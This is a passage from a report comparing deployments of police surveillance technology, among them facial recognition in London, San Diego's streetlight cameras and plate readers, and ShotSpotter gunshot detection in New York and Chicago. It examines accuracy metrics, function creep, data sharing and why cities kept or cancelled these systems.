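About 47% of the Met's correct alerts led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. An alert can be useful without an arrest, since police also look for missing people and check that offenders are obeying court orders. But the 99.5% precision figure includes every correct match, whether or not it was useful to police.

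Such alerts may become more common as police add more kinds of people to their lists, and false matches will increase as the lists get longer. Mansfield noted that all the Met's lists up to the time of the test had contained fewer than 10,000 images. A list of 100,000 would raise the expected false alerts at least tenfold at the same threshold. The force could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more people who are on the list.

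Critics also ask whether the results justify scanning so many people. In 2025, the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, or about three for every 10,000 scans, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The Met responds by pointing to the seriousness of the cases. More than a quarter of its 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls, according to Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The number of arrests per scan can't settle whether the scanning is justified, because arresting a rape suspect counts the same as arresting a minor offender, and because it doesn't show how many of those arrested the police would have found anyway.

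The evidence on whether live facial recognition reduces crime is weak. The Met reports that crime fell by 10.5% in the Croydon pilot area compared with the same period a year earlier, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the cameras caused the drop. According to Big Brother Watch, the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments in Essex.

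## Change of purpose: San Diego's streetlights and shared license plate data

British police still use live face matching mainly for its original purpose, finding wanted people, but San Diego police found new uses for the city's streetlight cameras. The city installed them to count cars and pedestrians. Detectives began using the footage in murder cases in 2018, and in 2020 they used it to investigate people at protests. After a public outcry, the city shut off the cameras and passed a law to control surveillance technology. It then approved new cameras with license plate readers, and in November 2026 it voted to shut those down too.

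### Streetlights that would pay for themselves

In 2016, city staff asked the council to approve $30,273,755 in lease financing from a branch of General Electric (GE). The City of San Diego's *Request for Council Action* (2016) proposed converting about 14,000 streetlights to LEDs, which would save an estimated $2.4 million a year. Savings and rebates would cover the payments, about $2.5 million in most years, leaving no surplus for other costs. The staff summary doesn't mention cameras, but the attached draft ordinance says the light poles could serve "traffic control, parking optimization, and public safety".

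The council approved the deal unanimously on December 13, 2016. The deal included about 4,200 sensor nodes with cameras, microphones and weather instruments, according to the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020). Every five minutes, each node converted what it had recorded into anonymous codes for events, such as a vehicle of a certain size passing at a certain speed, and sent them to a database open to the public. The video stayed on the node for five days before new footage overwrote it.

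### What the city got for its money

A county grand jury examined the program in 2022 and titled its report "Wasted Investments". The fullest accounts of the program are in the city's draft reply, *Proposed Response to Grand Jury Report* (2022), by San Diego's Office of the Independent Budget Analyst.

| | Request to the council, 2016 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LED lights | about 14,000 | 9,000 |
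| Energy savings | $2.4 million a year | $475,000 a year |
| Loan payments | about $2.5 million in most years, covered by savings and rebates | $1.65 million a year, mostly not covered |
| Running the sensors | not in the staff summary | about $2.4 million a year (2020 estimate) |

The city borrowed only $19.9 million, of which $11.8 million paid for the sensors and their first operating costs. The lights that the city never installed explain only part of the shortfall in savings, although the grand jury blamed them for it. At the promised rate per light, 9,000 lights would have saved about $1.5 million a year. The City of San Diego's 2019 fact sheet, *Smart Streetlights Project Overview*, lists the same expected savings from 8,000 lights. The actual savings were less than a third of that, and running the sensors would have cost about five times as much as the lights saved.

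The public data was disappointing too. Planetizen's *Unreliable Data, Contract Issues Slow San Diego's Smart Streetlights Program* (2020) reported that researchers and app developers asked for data every week and found it faulty or missing, and that only about a dozen of the 3,000 streetlights were producing information. The Budget Analyst reported that 2,005 of 3,051 installed sensors were fully operational in June 2020, but a working sensor may not have supplied usable public data. The city's Sustainability and Mobility Department concluded that the system could not produce the kinds of data it needed for planning.

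The video did work, and only the police could watch it. The Budget Analyst's office noted that by 2022, restoring remote access to the sensors would have benefited only the police.

### From a murder case to the protests

Police first requested footage in August 2018, after a killing downtown. *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020) quotes a police official who said the department had never seen video from the cameras before noticing one at the crime scene. Officers obtained direct access to the network later that year, and the department issued its own procedure for using it in March 2019. Most residents learned about the filming from media reports in 2019, according to Marx's *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”*.

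The city's fact sheet promised that police could request video only for "serious crimes", but the police procedure made severity one consideration among several. The first 246 requests included 44 for homicides or attempted homicides, but also 11 for vandalism and one for illegal dumping. In May and June 2020, police used the system at least 35 times over five days in connection with Black Lives Matter protests, and some of these cases were misdemeanors.

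The contract expired that June. By then GE had sold the business to Ubicquia, whose chief executive offered to keep giving police free access even after the sensors stopped collecting traffic and environmental data. The mayor accepted, so police would have kept using the sensors after they stopped serving the purpose for which the city had bought them.

Under further pressure, the mayor ordered a complete shutdown in September 2020, but the city couldn't cut power to the cameras without turning off the lights. Ubicquia offered to write software to turn off only the cameras, but later said it would do so only if it was paid for earlier work. In the end, the sensors lost their internet connection but kept recording, and police with a warrant could still collect footage by hand within five days.

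### How function creep happens

Function creep, the spread of a system to new purposes, is easiest when the hardware can do more than its original job requires. San Diego's traffic sensors only needed to send counts, but they also stored five days of video, which made them security cameras as well. The City Attorney's Office pointed out that the city could set the storage time to zero, presumably without losing the counts.

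Contract terms also made some uses easier than others. The city owned the video and the basic event codes, while GE owned the "processed data", including its analysis of traffic patterns. So the city depended on GE for much of the planning information but could give its police the video whenever it liked. The change of purpose that occurred involved data the city owned, but critics worried more about GE. NBC 7 San Diego's *Smart Streetlight Contract Gives Third Party Right to Sell Data* reported an attorney's view that the company had unrestricted rights to the data. The City Attorney's Office replied that the city controlled the video and that GE reported selling none of the anonymous data.

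Each new use was also easier to arrange than the first. Building a camera network for detectives would have taken a budget, a contract and a council vote. Once the network existed, an investigator needed a commanding officer to approve a written request. Using the footage still cost money, and the police procedure warned that those costs needed careful management.

San Diego's police did not need anyone's approval to start using the streetlights. They discussed the streetlights with other departments and then went ahead, and no law required them to ask the council or tell the public. Transport for London at least had a steering group and a privacy assessment to revisit when it turned its station trial towards fare evaders.

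### Was the police use foreseeable?

Goodman and Paul argue that the contract made surveillance a likely use of the energy-saving lights from the start, rather than an accident, and that nobody had the job of noticing this. There is good evidence for their view. The price schedule listed a "Situational Awareness" service that gave access to photos and video, and the ordinance named public safety as a purpose. The City Attorney's Office cited both in 2020 to show what the council had approved.

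However, public safety can also mean safer crossings, and the City of San Diego's launch announcement, *“Smart Streetlights” to be Deployed in San Diego*, mentioned helping first responders in emergencies. Neither the police nor the fire department helped choose the camera locations. A week after the vote, La Prensa San Diego noted that the council's resolution described only the project's energy-saving features.

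The two readings are compatible. Anyone who read the whole contract could have foreseen police use, but the police don't seem to have planned it. Even a sincere promise about a system's purpose is therefore weak protection against other uses. A council that wants to know how a system might be used has to ask what the equipment can do and who will own the recordings.

### What the solved cases can show

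Police and prosecutors defended the cameras by counting cases. On January 28, 2020, the City Attorney's Office published three different counts. Its report said the cameras had helped solve more than 100 crimes, its *10 Things You Should Know About Smart Streetlights* (2020) said more than 200, and its press release, *City Attorney Updates Public on Smart Streetlights* (2020), said they had helped investigate nearly 250. The report also lists the types of crime in which the cameras "assisted", but these add up to 246, the number of cases in which police had asked for video. The list therefore counts requests, including any that turned up nothing useful.

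The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report Smart Streetlights* gives a later and more informative breakdown of about 400 uses. The department believed that 100 of those crimes would have gone unsolved without the video and that the video significantly helped with another 100. The other 200 may or may not have benefited. When someone contrasted the 400 uses with about 500,000 cases over the same period, the department answered that success should be measured against the number of times it used the cameras, which gives 50%. That rate is a fair measure of whether a request is worth making, but it doesn't measure how much the network improved the city's overall success in solving crimes.

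Some individual cases are convincing by themselves. After a murder in October 2018, the cameras followed a disguised suspect for ten blocks until he took off his mask. In a fatal collision, video showed that the driver whose wife had died was not at fault, contrary to the other driver's claim. Footage of a sheriff's deputy shooting a fleeing man later helped convict the deputy.

The claim about 100 otherwise unsolvable crimes is harder to accept, because it rests on the department's judgment of what would have happened without video. Police mostly asked for footage in serious cases, which tend to get more detectives and more of other kinds of evidence. A comparison group would have helped, and the city could have formed one because about a third of the installed sensors were not fully working in June 2020. Police could have compared how often they solved similar crimes near working sensors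 and near broken ones. If the breakdowns were unrelated to local crime or policing, the difference would have been a reasonable estimate of the cameras' effect.

### The surveillance ordinance and the return of the cameras

The campaign against the streetlights produced two laws in 2022. One created a Privacy Advisory Board of nine volunteers, with places for experts in law, auditing and computer security. The other, the surveillance ordinance, requires the board to review surveillance technology and the council to approve it. Before approval, city staff must hold community meetings and submit an impact report and a policy on permitted uses (Wray, 2023, *San Diego police bid to reinstate smart streetlights*). The council then reviews each technology every year.

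The grand jury wanted police to regain access immediately, without waiting for the board, because of rising crime. The city's draft reply rejected this and noted that crime was low by historical standards.

In March 2023, police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras combined with plate readers. About 75% of the old equipment had failed by then. This time, police chose the locations, partly from data on violent crime. The new hardware could also count vehicles and pedestrians, which was the streetlights' original purpose, but police told the Privacy Advisory Board that the city did not want this function (Lara, 2023, *The San Diego Police Department's Response to the Privacy Advisory Board's Questions*). Activating it or other features, such as audio recording, would require another review.

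Public support depended on the purpose. In a police-commissioned survey of 914 residents, 42% said plate readers would make them feel safer and 13% said less safe. More than half were at least somewhat comfortable with police using cameras to investigate violent crime, but fewer than 40% were very comfortable with police using them for traffic and parking violations.

The board objected that police had not provided enough information about the vendors, the design or possible alternatives. The council approved the proposal anyway in August 2023. Flock Safety supplied the plate readers. The system cost $1.5 million to install and about $2 million a year to run at full size.

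For 2024, the San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) lists more than 140,000 searches and 82,159 hotlist alerts. The system contributed to 294 cases, which led to 208 arrests and the recovery of 223 stolen vehicles. About 95% of the alerts concerned stolen or lost plates, and the department doesn't report how many alerts were misreads or came from outdated entries. The department says plate data aided a third of that year's 35 homicide investigations and that four would have gone unsolved without the data.

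The department acknowledges that it had no baseline for measures such as how long cases take to solve. It finds a drop of more than 20% in vehicle thefts encouraging but concedes that it is hard to tell whether the cameras caused it. Only 41 cameras were active in mid-January, and some of the 500 were still not installed at the end of the year. Because the cameras went up gradually, comparing thefts in areas that got them early with thefts in areas that got them late would be more informative than the citywide total.

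### Plate data outside the city

The October 2025 report was a revision for the Privacy Advisory Board's annual review. The first version had omitted an incident in which a wrong setting let other California agencies search San Diego's cameras for almost three weeks after the launch. The city's contract and policy prohibited this access. The department puts the number of searches at 12,914, although its daily figures add up to 12,814. An internal audit found the wrong setting in January 2024, and Flock corrected it the same day. In April 2025 the department ordered quarterly audits and a log of shared data, and that June it acknowledged that the first version had omitted the incident.

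The report also describes the department sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies in "a few serious cases" in 2024. Its appendix lists 132 searches for federal agencies, joint task forces and Canada's national police, and two for police in New Hampshire. Sixty were for a narcotics task force, and ten were for Homeland Security Investigations and Customs and Border Protection. The department says none concerned immigration. It had told the board in May 2023 that state law prohibited sharing plate data outside California, but it stopped doing so only in 2025, after guidance from the state justice department.

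In these cases San Diego officers ran the searches themselves and passed on the results, so blocking outside agencies from the database would not have prevented the sharing. In October 2025, the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights described several ways license plate data could reach immigration authorities in Washington State. Some local police had enabled direct sharing with the US Border Patrol, others appeared to have exposed their data without explicitly authorizing it, and some officers ran searches on behalf of immigration authorities.

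San Francisco's license plate data passed through a longer chain of organizations. In a May 2026 audit, the city's police found 299 searches over about a year for roughly three dozen federal and out-of-state agencies, according to *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026). San Francisco had given access to a regional intelligence center, which had given night-time access to analysts at the Western States Information Network. Those analysts ran the searches for the outside agencies. The same searches covered more than 500 other agencies' networks, and San Francisco's police say they were the first to notice.

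The police chief said that none of the searches mentioned immigration enforcement. His statement relies on the reasons analysts entered for their searches, and an audit can't easily detect a false or vague reason. The department also said that no outside agency had ever had direct access. Brian Hofer of Secure Justice, a civil rights group, disputed this and counted 1.7 million queries from 3,841 agencies outside California in 2024 and 2025. The city's audit covered only searches from May 2025 onward, so it can't rule out earlier access.

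San Francisco cut off the regional center but still shares data with 319 California agencies, any of which could pass on results. A city can train and discipline its own officers, but it has much less control over what its partners' partners do with those results.

### The vote to shut it down

San Diego police internal affairs investigators also used the city's plate readers in six inquiries into employees, and in one case tracked an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The department said its rules allowed this because authorized uses were not limited to criminal investigations. The written policy permits "official law enforcement purposes such as" several listed examples, and this wording is broad enough to allow new uses without a new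 vote.

Council support was already weakening over fears about immigration enforcement. In October 2026, the budget committee voted unanimously to end the program. Police Chief Scott Wahl responded that plate readers had worked in more than 900 cases, according to *With unanimous committee vote, San Diego moves closer to turning off Flock* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the immigrant advocacy group PANA reposted. After the tracking case emerged, two more members withdrew their support, creating a veto-proof majority for ending the program.

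On November 16, the council voted 7–0 to end authorization for the plate readers and 5–2 to end it for the streetlight cameras. It kept dozens of other police surveillance technologies. All officers except two administrators lost access by noon the next day, and Flock confirmed that Friday that it had disconnected its services. Ubicquia will remove the cameras at no cost to the city, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), another Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA.

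The ordinance hadn't prevented the searches for federal agencies or the tracking of the officer. But it required the police to publish figures, and it gave the council regular chances to withdraw approval. The shutdown was much quicker than in 2020, when the city couldn't turn off its own cameras.

### Why an accuracy test doesn't carry over

The streetlight sensors produced poor traffic data but useful police evidence. Traffic planners need counts that are right on average over many days, while detectives may need one clear picture of one person. San Diego's police found that cameras on lower streetlights gave clearer images, which a test of vehicle counts might never have revealed.

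Plate readers have a similar problem when police use them to reconstruct someone's movements rather than to find a stolen car. Suppose each camera reads 90% of passing plates correctly and the errors are independent. A stolen car that passes five cameras is almost certain to trigger at least one alert, and an officer can check the photograph before acting. But the chance that all five reads are correct is only 59%. An investigator tracing the car's route would often find a gap, which could mean either a misread or a different road, and even a complete record wouldn't identify the driver.

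A new purpose can also change who checks the result and how much harm an error does. A wrong vehicle count slightly distorts a traffic plan, while a wrong match can lead to an armed stop. Accuracy tests also can't determine whether a use is acceptable. The searches run for federal agencies and the tracking of the officer may have returned only correct plate reads, which would all have counted as successes in a test of the software.

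## Contracts, audits and cancellations: Orlando, New York, San José and Chicago

San Diego's council ended its license plate program without a public figure for how many of the alerts were wrong. Orlando, Florida, had earlier dropped a face-matching system before anyone could measure its errors. New York, San José and Chicago have published far more about gunshot detection, which uses microphones instead of cameras. Buyers of either technology have to decide which errors to count, who bears their consequences, and what to do about alerts that nobody can check.

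### Orlando: two pilots and no accuracy result

In December 2017, Orlando began testing Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software, on live city cameras. Officers were to upload a photograph of a person and receive an alert if that person passed a camera. *Orlando police quit using Amazon's facial recognition tech* (Shaban, 2018) reports that the first pilot used five cameras at police headquarters and three downtown. Police officers volunteered as test subjects. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) drew national attention to the pilot in May 2018, and the city let it end in June. IAPP reported that officials then asked for a second pilot, saying the first had provided valuable information. The second pilot ran from October 2018 to July 2019.

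Orlando Weekly published the fullest account of what went wrong. A person who helped with the first installation said that the city's cameras had too low a resolution and hung so high that they showed only the tops of people's heads. The video feeds also disconnected at random. Amazon offered its own cameras, but the city declined. In the second pilot, the city had only enough bandwidth to run the software on one camera, and even that feed was unreliable. More than a year after the start, the city's chief information officer, Rosa Akhtarkhavari, said, "We've never gotten to the point to test images."

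A lack of resources prevented noticeable progress on configuration and testing, according to the closing memo to the city council, which Government Technology's *Orlando Police Halt Limited Testing of Amazon’s Rekognition* also covered. The pilots therefore produced no accuracy result. The police chief still said between the two pilots that the city had "made good strides", and the ACLU said at the end that Amazon's technology "doesn't work". The evidence supports only the narrower claim that Orlando couldn't get its cameras and network to supply usable pictures.

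A University of Central Florida team had a similar experience in 2017 when it tested software for recognizing actions on ten of the city's cameras. The test ended after a year with little progress, mainly because the city lacked staff to maintain the system. A better face-matching model would not have solved either problem.

### New York: a contract that counts false alerts as successes

ShotSpotter, the most widely used gunshot detection system in the United States, is a network of microphones mounted above the street. Software picks out bangs that might be gunfire and locates each one by comparing when the sound reached different microphones. An employee of the company, now called SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. The monitor therefore combines software with a human reviewer.

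New York's police department (NYPD) started using ShotSpotter in 2014 and had paid $45.4 million for it by June 2023. The city's chief financial officer examined the contract in 2024 in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*. It requires a score of at least 90% each month, calculated as:

Score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + missed incidents + false negatives)

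A "missed incident" is a confirmed shooting that the system did not detect. A "false negative" is one that the system detected but the software or the reviewer dismissed. Both are misses in the usual sense, so the formula looks like recall, but it counts every alert as correct, including those set off by fireworks.

A false alert therefore improves the score. In February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts for Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts, all for fireworks, the score would have been 90%, even though it had detected no more shootings. If a borough's score is too low in two months of a quarter, the company owes a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, but it owes nothing for false alerts. This gives it a financial reason to send alerts for doubtful sounds, although the auditors did not show that its reviewers did so.

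The formula also omits many misses. The standard covers only unsilenced outdoor gunfire from ammunition larger than .25 caliber, and the police can report a miss only if they learn of the shooting another way, such as from a 911 call. A gunshot that the microphones don't detect and nobody reports doesn't affect the score.

Even so, Manhattan's score was below 90% in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. The company blamed noise and dense buildings in Harlem, and moved or replaced sensors. In the first half of 2023, all five boroughs scored above 90%.

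In all of 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 misses, a score of 88%. The auditors don't give the share of those alerts that police confirmed as shootings. If it was between 8% and 20%, the range they found in the months they sampled, the system detected only about 36% to 59% of Manhattan's confirmed shootings.

### What the New York auditors measured

The auditors checked eight months of alerts against police records. They chose July 2022 because it had the lowest contract score of that fiscal year and September 2022 because it was the latest month available, then added January to June 2023. Police had confirmed 20% and 17% of the alerts as shootings in the two 2022 months, and between 8% and 13% in the 2023 months. The auditors caution that their results can't be projected to other months.

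They looked most closely at June 2023:

| Police finding at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |

Officers spent an average of 32 minutes on each unconfirmed alert and 20 minutes on each unfounded one, or about 427 hours in the month. The total is an estimate because officers don't always leave at the recorded closing time, and it would double if two officers attended each call.

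The main argument for ShotSpotter is speed. The auditors found that police reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 calls about outdoor gunfire (3:50 against 5:28). Public data appeared to show a five-minute difference, but that comparison included 911 calls about robberies and other emergencies.

Both times start when the police receive the report. ShotSpotter took another 43 seconds on average to analyze the sound, so its lead over someone who called 911 immediately would be only 55 seconds. The NYPD pointed out that people often hesitate before calling. If a caller waits two minutes, the lead grows to almost three minutes.

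The department disagreed with the recommendation not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. It argued that losing ShotSpotter could endanger the public and that there wasn't time for an evaluation before the contract expired. It also said confirmed shootings were a poor measure because evidence can turn up after officers leave, but it did not track how often this happened. SoundThinking likewise said the auditors had focused on the wrong metrics, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*.

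The NYPD could have published confirmation rates much earlier. Brooklyn Defenders, a public defense organization, obtained data showing that the department had tracked them since 2015.

### Why "unconfirmed" doesn't mean "false"

When New York City Comptroller Brad Lander returned the ShotSpotter renewal contract in February 2025, he said that false positives sent officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). That figure matches the total for June 2023 if the 82% of alerts that police couldn't confirm are counted as false along with the 5% that they found to be something else.

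Real gunfire often leaves little evidence for officers to find. A revolver doesn't eject its shell casings, a bullet may land streets away, and they may search the wrong yard in the dark. Confirmation can also be wrong, because the NYPD counts a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirmation, and the caller may have heard the same firework that the microphones picked up.

This rule also makes the potentially most valuable alerts, those for gunfire nobody else reports, the hardest to confirm, because confirmation then requires physical evidence or a witness. In June 2023, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no matching 911 call. ShotSpotter therefore alerted police to roughly one confirmed shooting a day that they might not otherwise have heard about, and perhaps to others they couldn't confirm.

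SoundThinking argues that most gunfire goes unreported. Its *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites an estimate that only about 12% of incidents lead to a 911 call. That estimate comes from a 2016 study of Washington, DC, that used ShotSpotter data to measure how much gunfire there was. If half the alerts had been false, the share of real gunfire that people reported would have been about twice as high.

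When some alerts remain unresolved, a city can at least report a range for precision. Counting every unresolved alert as false gives the lower limit, and counting every one as correct gives the upper limit.

| City and period | Confirmed | Shown to be false | Unresolved | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | 13% | 5% | 82% | 13–95% |
| San José, first four months of 2023 pilot | 50% | 34% | 16% | 50–66% |
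| San José, after recalibration in July 2023 | 81% | 7% | 12% | 81–93% |

Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) reports the San José figures, which are for a competing system from Flock Safety, which also makes plate readers. The two San José ranges don't overlap, so precision must have improved unless police misclassified alerts. New York's range is so wide that the system could be excellent or very poor. We can't conclude that Flock's product is better than ShotSpotter, because the two police forces may have searched differently or required different evidence.

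The improvement in San José may have had a cost. If Flock made the sensors less sensitive, they may also have missed more gunfire.

San José requires its police to disclose accuracy data for gunshot detection, and Wired reported that it appeared to be the only city to do so. The city's Digital Privacy Office published the first figures in May 2024. The requirement let residents see the poor early results as well as the better later ones.

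### Chicago: 50,176 alerts and incomplete records

Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract with ShotSpotter in 2018 and became the company's largest customer. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the city's Office of Inspector General, examined alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police responded to 50,176 alerts, of which 4,556 led to a record of a probable gun crime.

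That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The Inspector General kept 8,379 records marked as duplicates in the analysis, about as many as the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome. If these are largely the same records, 10.9% is the fairer figure. Neither percentage measures the system's precision, because officers closed most of the other alerts under a catch-all code, "Other Police Service", which doesn't distinguish a firework from a gunshot that left no evidence.

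Police documented at least one investigatory stop after 1,056 of the alerts, and recovered guns in 152 of those cases. The records of stops were also incomplete, so the reviewers read a sample of 72 reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match an alert by number. In ten of them, officers cited the number of past alerts in the area as a reason for a stop or a search. In one case, a man made a rude gesture at officers and had something heavy in his pocket. They thought it might be a gun, partly because of the many alerts nearby, but found no weapon.

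These cases show how false alerts can cause harm long after officers dismiss them. A neighborhood with many false alerts from fireworks can look more dangerous in police records, and officers may then treat its residents with more suspicion. Counting only the stops made in direct response to an alert would miss this effect.

The Inspector General concluded that the available data did not clearly demonstrate ShotSpotter's value and might not be good enough to settle the question. SoundThinking responds in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the report audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked. That is a fair description of the data, but a city pays for both the tool and the police work that follows its alerts.

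### The argument over Chicago's cancellation

While running for mayor, Brandon Johnson promised to end the contract. He called ShotSpotter unreliable and objected to its cost of $9 million a year, according to OPB's *Chicago will drop controversial ShotSpotter gunfire detection system Portland considered* (2024). His campaign also pointed to the death of Adam Toledo, a 13-year-old whom a police officer shot in 2021 while responding to an alert. That objection concerns what armed officers do after an alert, so it would apply even if every alert were correct.

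Topper and Ferrazares (2023), in *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times*, found that sending officers to about 70 ShotSpotter alerts a day delayed their response to 911 emergencies. Dispatch took about a minute longer and arrival nearly two minutes longer, according to figures quoted by Tech Policy Press. ShotSpotter also routinely failed to detect shootings, according to an analysis of its coverage area reported by Type Investigations (2024).

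Supporters of ShotSpotter, including the police superintendent, wanted the fastest possible response to gunfire. The 8th District Police Council argued in its *Public Comment on the Future of ShotSpotter* (2024) that a force losing officers needed every available tool. The 12th Police District Council (2024) welcomed the cancellation. The city council voted to let the superintendent sign a new contract, but Johnson vetoed it, according to The DePaulia, and the alerts stopped in September 2024.

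In the first half of 2025, homicides fell 37.5% from a year earlier in the areas that had lost their sensors, compared with 30% citywide, while violent crime fell about 18% in both. These figures come from an analysis by Rob Vargas of the University of Chicago, reported in WTTW News' *CPD Data Shows Steep Drop in Shootings, Homicides* (2025). The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police response times improved by 2.36 minutes in those areas and 1.10 minutes elsewhere. The difference is consistent with officers having lost time to alerts, but other changes in policing could also explain it.

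Vargas's comparison is good evidence against the fear that removing ShotSpotter would cause a surge in violence, but it can't show whether the system saved lives by getting help to wounded people sooner. In a city with several hundred homicides a year, a few dozen deaths caused by slower help could easily go unnoticed within a 30% drop.

CWB Chicago, a crime news site that opposed the cancellation, had counted 54 people by August 2025 who were found shot in cases where nobody had called 911 or callers had given a poor location. But some of those shootings might not have triggered an alert, and an alert might not have changed what happened to the victim.

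The most relevant evidence compares shooting victims on either side of the boundaries between police districts with and without ShotSpotter sensors. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024) presented an early version of this comparison. The Star Tribune reported that the fatality rate was about four percentage points lower on the side with sensors, against an overall rate of 17%.

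A November 2026 working paper by six researchers, reported by Hecke (2026) in *Study*, used data on more than 41,000 victims to estimate that ShotSpotter may have prevented about 49 deaths a year, but the result was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that a conclusive test would need about 87 years of Chicago data, so they asked instead whether the system was likely to be worth its price. The US government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so preventing two deaths every three years would cover the $9 million annual contract. They estimated a 70% to 99.6% chance that benefits exceeded costs, with the highest figure assuming that ShotSpotter did not cause more shootings.

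This is a sensible way to decide under uncertainty, and it explains why an effect too small to detect could still justify the contract. But the comparison Hecke describes is only with the contract price, and leaves out officers' time, slower responses to other emergencies and unnecessary searches. If slower responses led to even a few deaths elsewhere, those deaths would matter far more than the price.

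### Milwaukee: did analytics change crime or clearance rates?

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns gunshot detection on its own. Milwaukee connected it to cameras, and Lawrence, Peterson and colleagues evaluated the results for the Urban Institute, a research organization, in *Optimizing the Use of Video Technology to Improve Criminal Justice Outcomes* (2024). By January 2018, the city had expanded its network from 42 cameras to 87, including nine plate readers. It also programmed 17 movable cameras to turn automatically when a gunshot alert came from within 500 feet.

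The researchers measured crime before and after the change, then compared the trend with that in similar places that did not get the technology.

| Technology and type of crime | Change after installation | Change relative to matched areas |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras linked to gunshot alerts: violent crime | −32% | +3% |
| Cameras linked to gunshot alerts: crimes with a firearm | −31% | −10% |
| Plate readers: motor vehicle theft | −25% | +9% |
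| Plate readers: property crime | −14% | +10% |

All the figures in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the right-hand column are. Without the comparison to matched areas, the city could have credited the cameras with reducing violent crime by almost a third. Crime was falling across Milwaukee, and a new police chief had taken over in the quarter when the equipment was installed. However, the test of gunshot-linked cameras covered only 17 intersections, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

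Across all intersections with new cameras, violent crime rose by 25% relative to matched areas. Lawrence and colleagues think the cameras probably captured crimes that police would otherwise have missed. If so, cameras that work well can make an area look more dangerous, and recorded crime is a poor measure of their success.

The evaluation does not report clearance rates, the share of crimes that police solve. It includes arrests, but several arrest figures are identical to those for aggravated assault, apparently because of a copying error. A separate study of gunshot detection in Chicago and Kansas City found no improvement in clearance rates and no reduction in shootings, according to Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*.

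Interviews with Milwaukee's staff suggest why the analytics achieved so little. After a gunshot alert, the cameras were supposed to zoom out to catch anyone fleeing. Instead, they zoomed in on the pavement and sometimes filmed it for hours because they didn't return to their previous position. The vendor took several months to fix some of the problems.

The plate readers produced enough alerts to cover the operators' screens, and dismissing an alert could reset the whole camera display. Investigators still liked being able to search the plate data and review footage later, and most of those interviewed wanted more plate readers. The equipment may have helped investigations even though it failed as a source of live alerts.

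### Why cities dropped or kept these systems

Measured accuracy did not decide any of the cancellations. Orlando had no result to judge and blamed a lack of resources. Chicago's mayor cited reliability, but he had campaigned on a promise to cancel the system, and the city's Inspector General had said the data might not settle whether it was worthwhile. In Los Angeles and San Diego, worries about data sharing and control mattered more than error rates.

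In New York, the police wanted to renew their contract despite the audit. The Comptroller returned the contract because it added an optional fourth year to a three-year renewal and lacked some legal approvals. His office could reject it only on procedural grounds, so the low confirmation rate did not affect the decision.

Chicago's decision may not last. In November 2026, voters overwhelmingly backed a return to gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum (CBS News, *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*). Two weeks later, the city council set a 30-day deadline for the city's head of purchasing to choose a supplier for the new system or account for the hold-up (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

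The city invited bids for a system that could report incidents within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. The contract will need to define accuracy more carefully than New York's did. If accuracy means alert precision, the result will depend on how the city counts unconfirmed alerts. New York's alerts from June 2023 would score 95% if the unconfirmed ones counted as correct and 13% if they counted as false.

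## Why field results differ from test scores: the cases compared

Twelve deployments have left enough of a public record to compare, but their operators and auditors measured different things.

| System | Task | Measured | Not measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French trial, 2024 | Eight kinds of event | False alerts, by event | Misses, apart from occasional checks | No verdict; taken up again for the 2030 Winter Games |
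| Willesden Green | 11 station uses | Alerts and acknowledgments | Overall precision, misses | Ended; later trials focus on tracks and platform edges |
| Roseville | Wanted plates | Misreads among alerts | Outdated entries, misses | Kept |
| Los Angeles | Wanted plates | Recoveries, arrests, cars not stolen | Misreads, results from pole cameras | One supplier's contract lapsed; talks on a new one |
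| Oakland | Wanted plates | Matches, logged successes | Misreads, outdated entries | Kept, with stolen-car notifications off |
| San Diego | Traffic counts, later police evidence and plates | Uses, cases, alerts | Wrong alerts | Ended in November 2026 |
| Metropolitan Police | Wanted faces | False alerts, arrests | Misses in live use | Expanded |
| British Transport Police | Wanted faces | Scans, alerts | Misses | Extended |
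| Orlando | Wanted faces | Nothing about accuracy | Precision, misses | Dropped |
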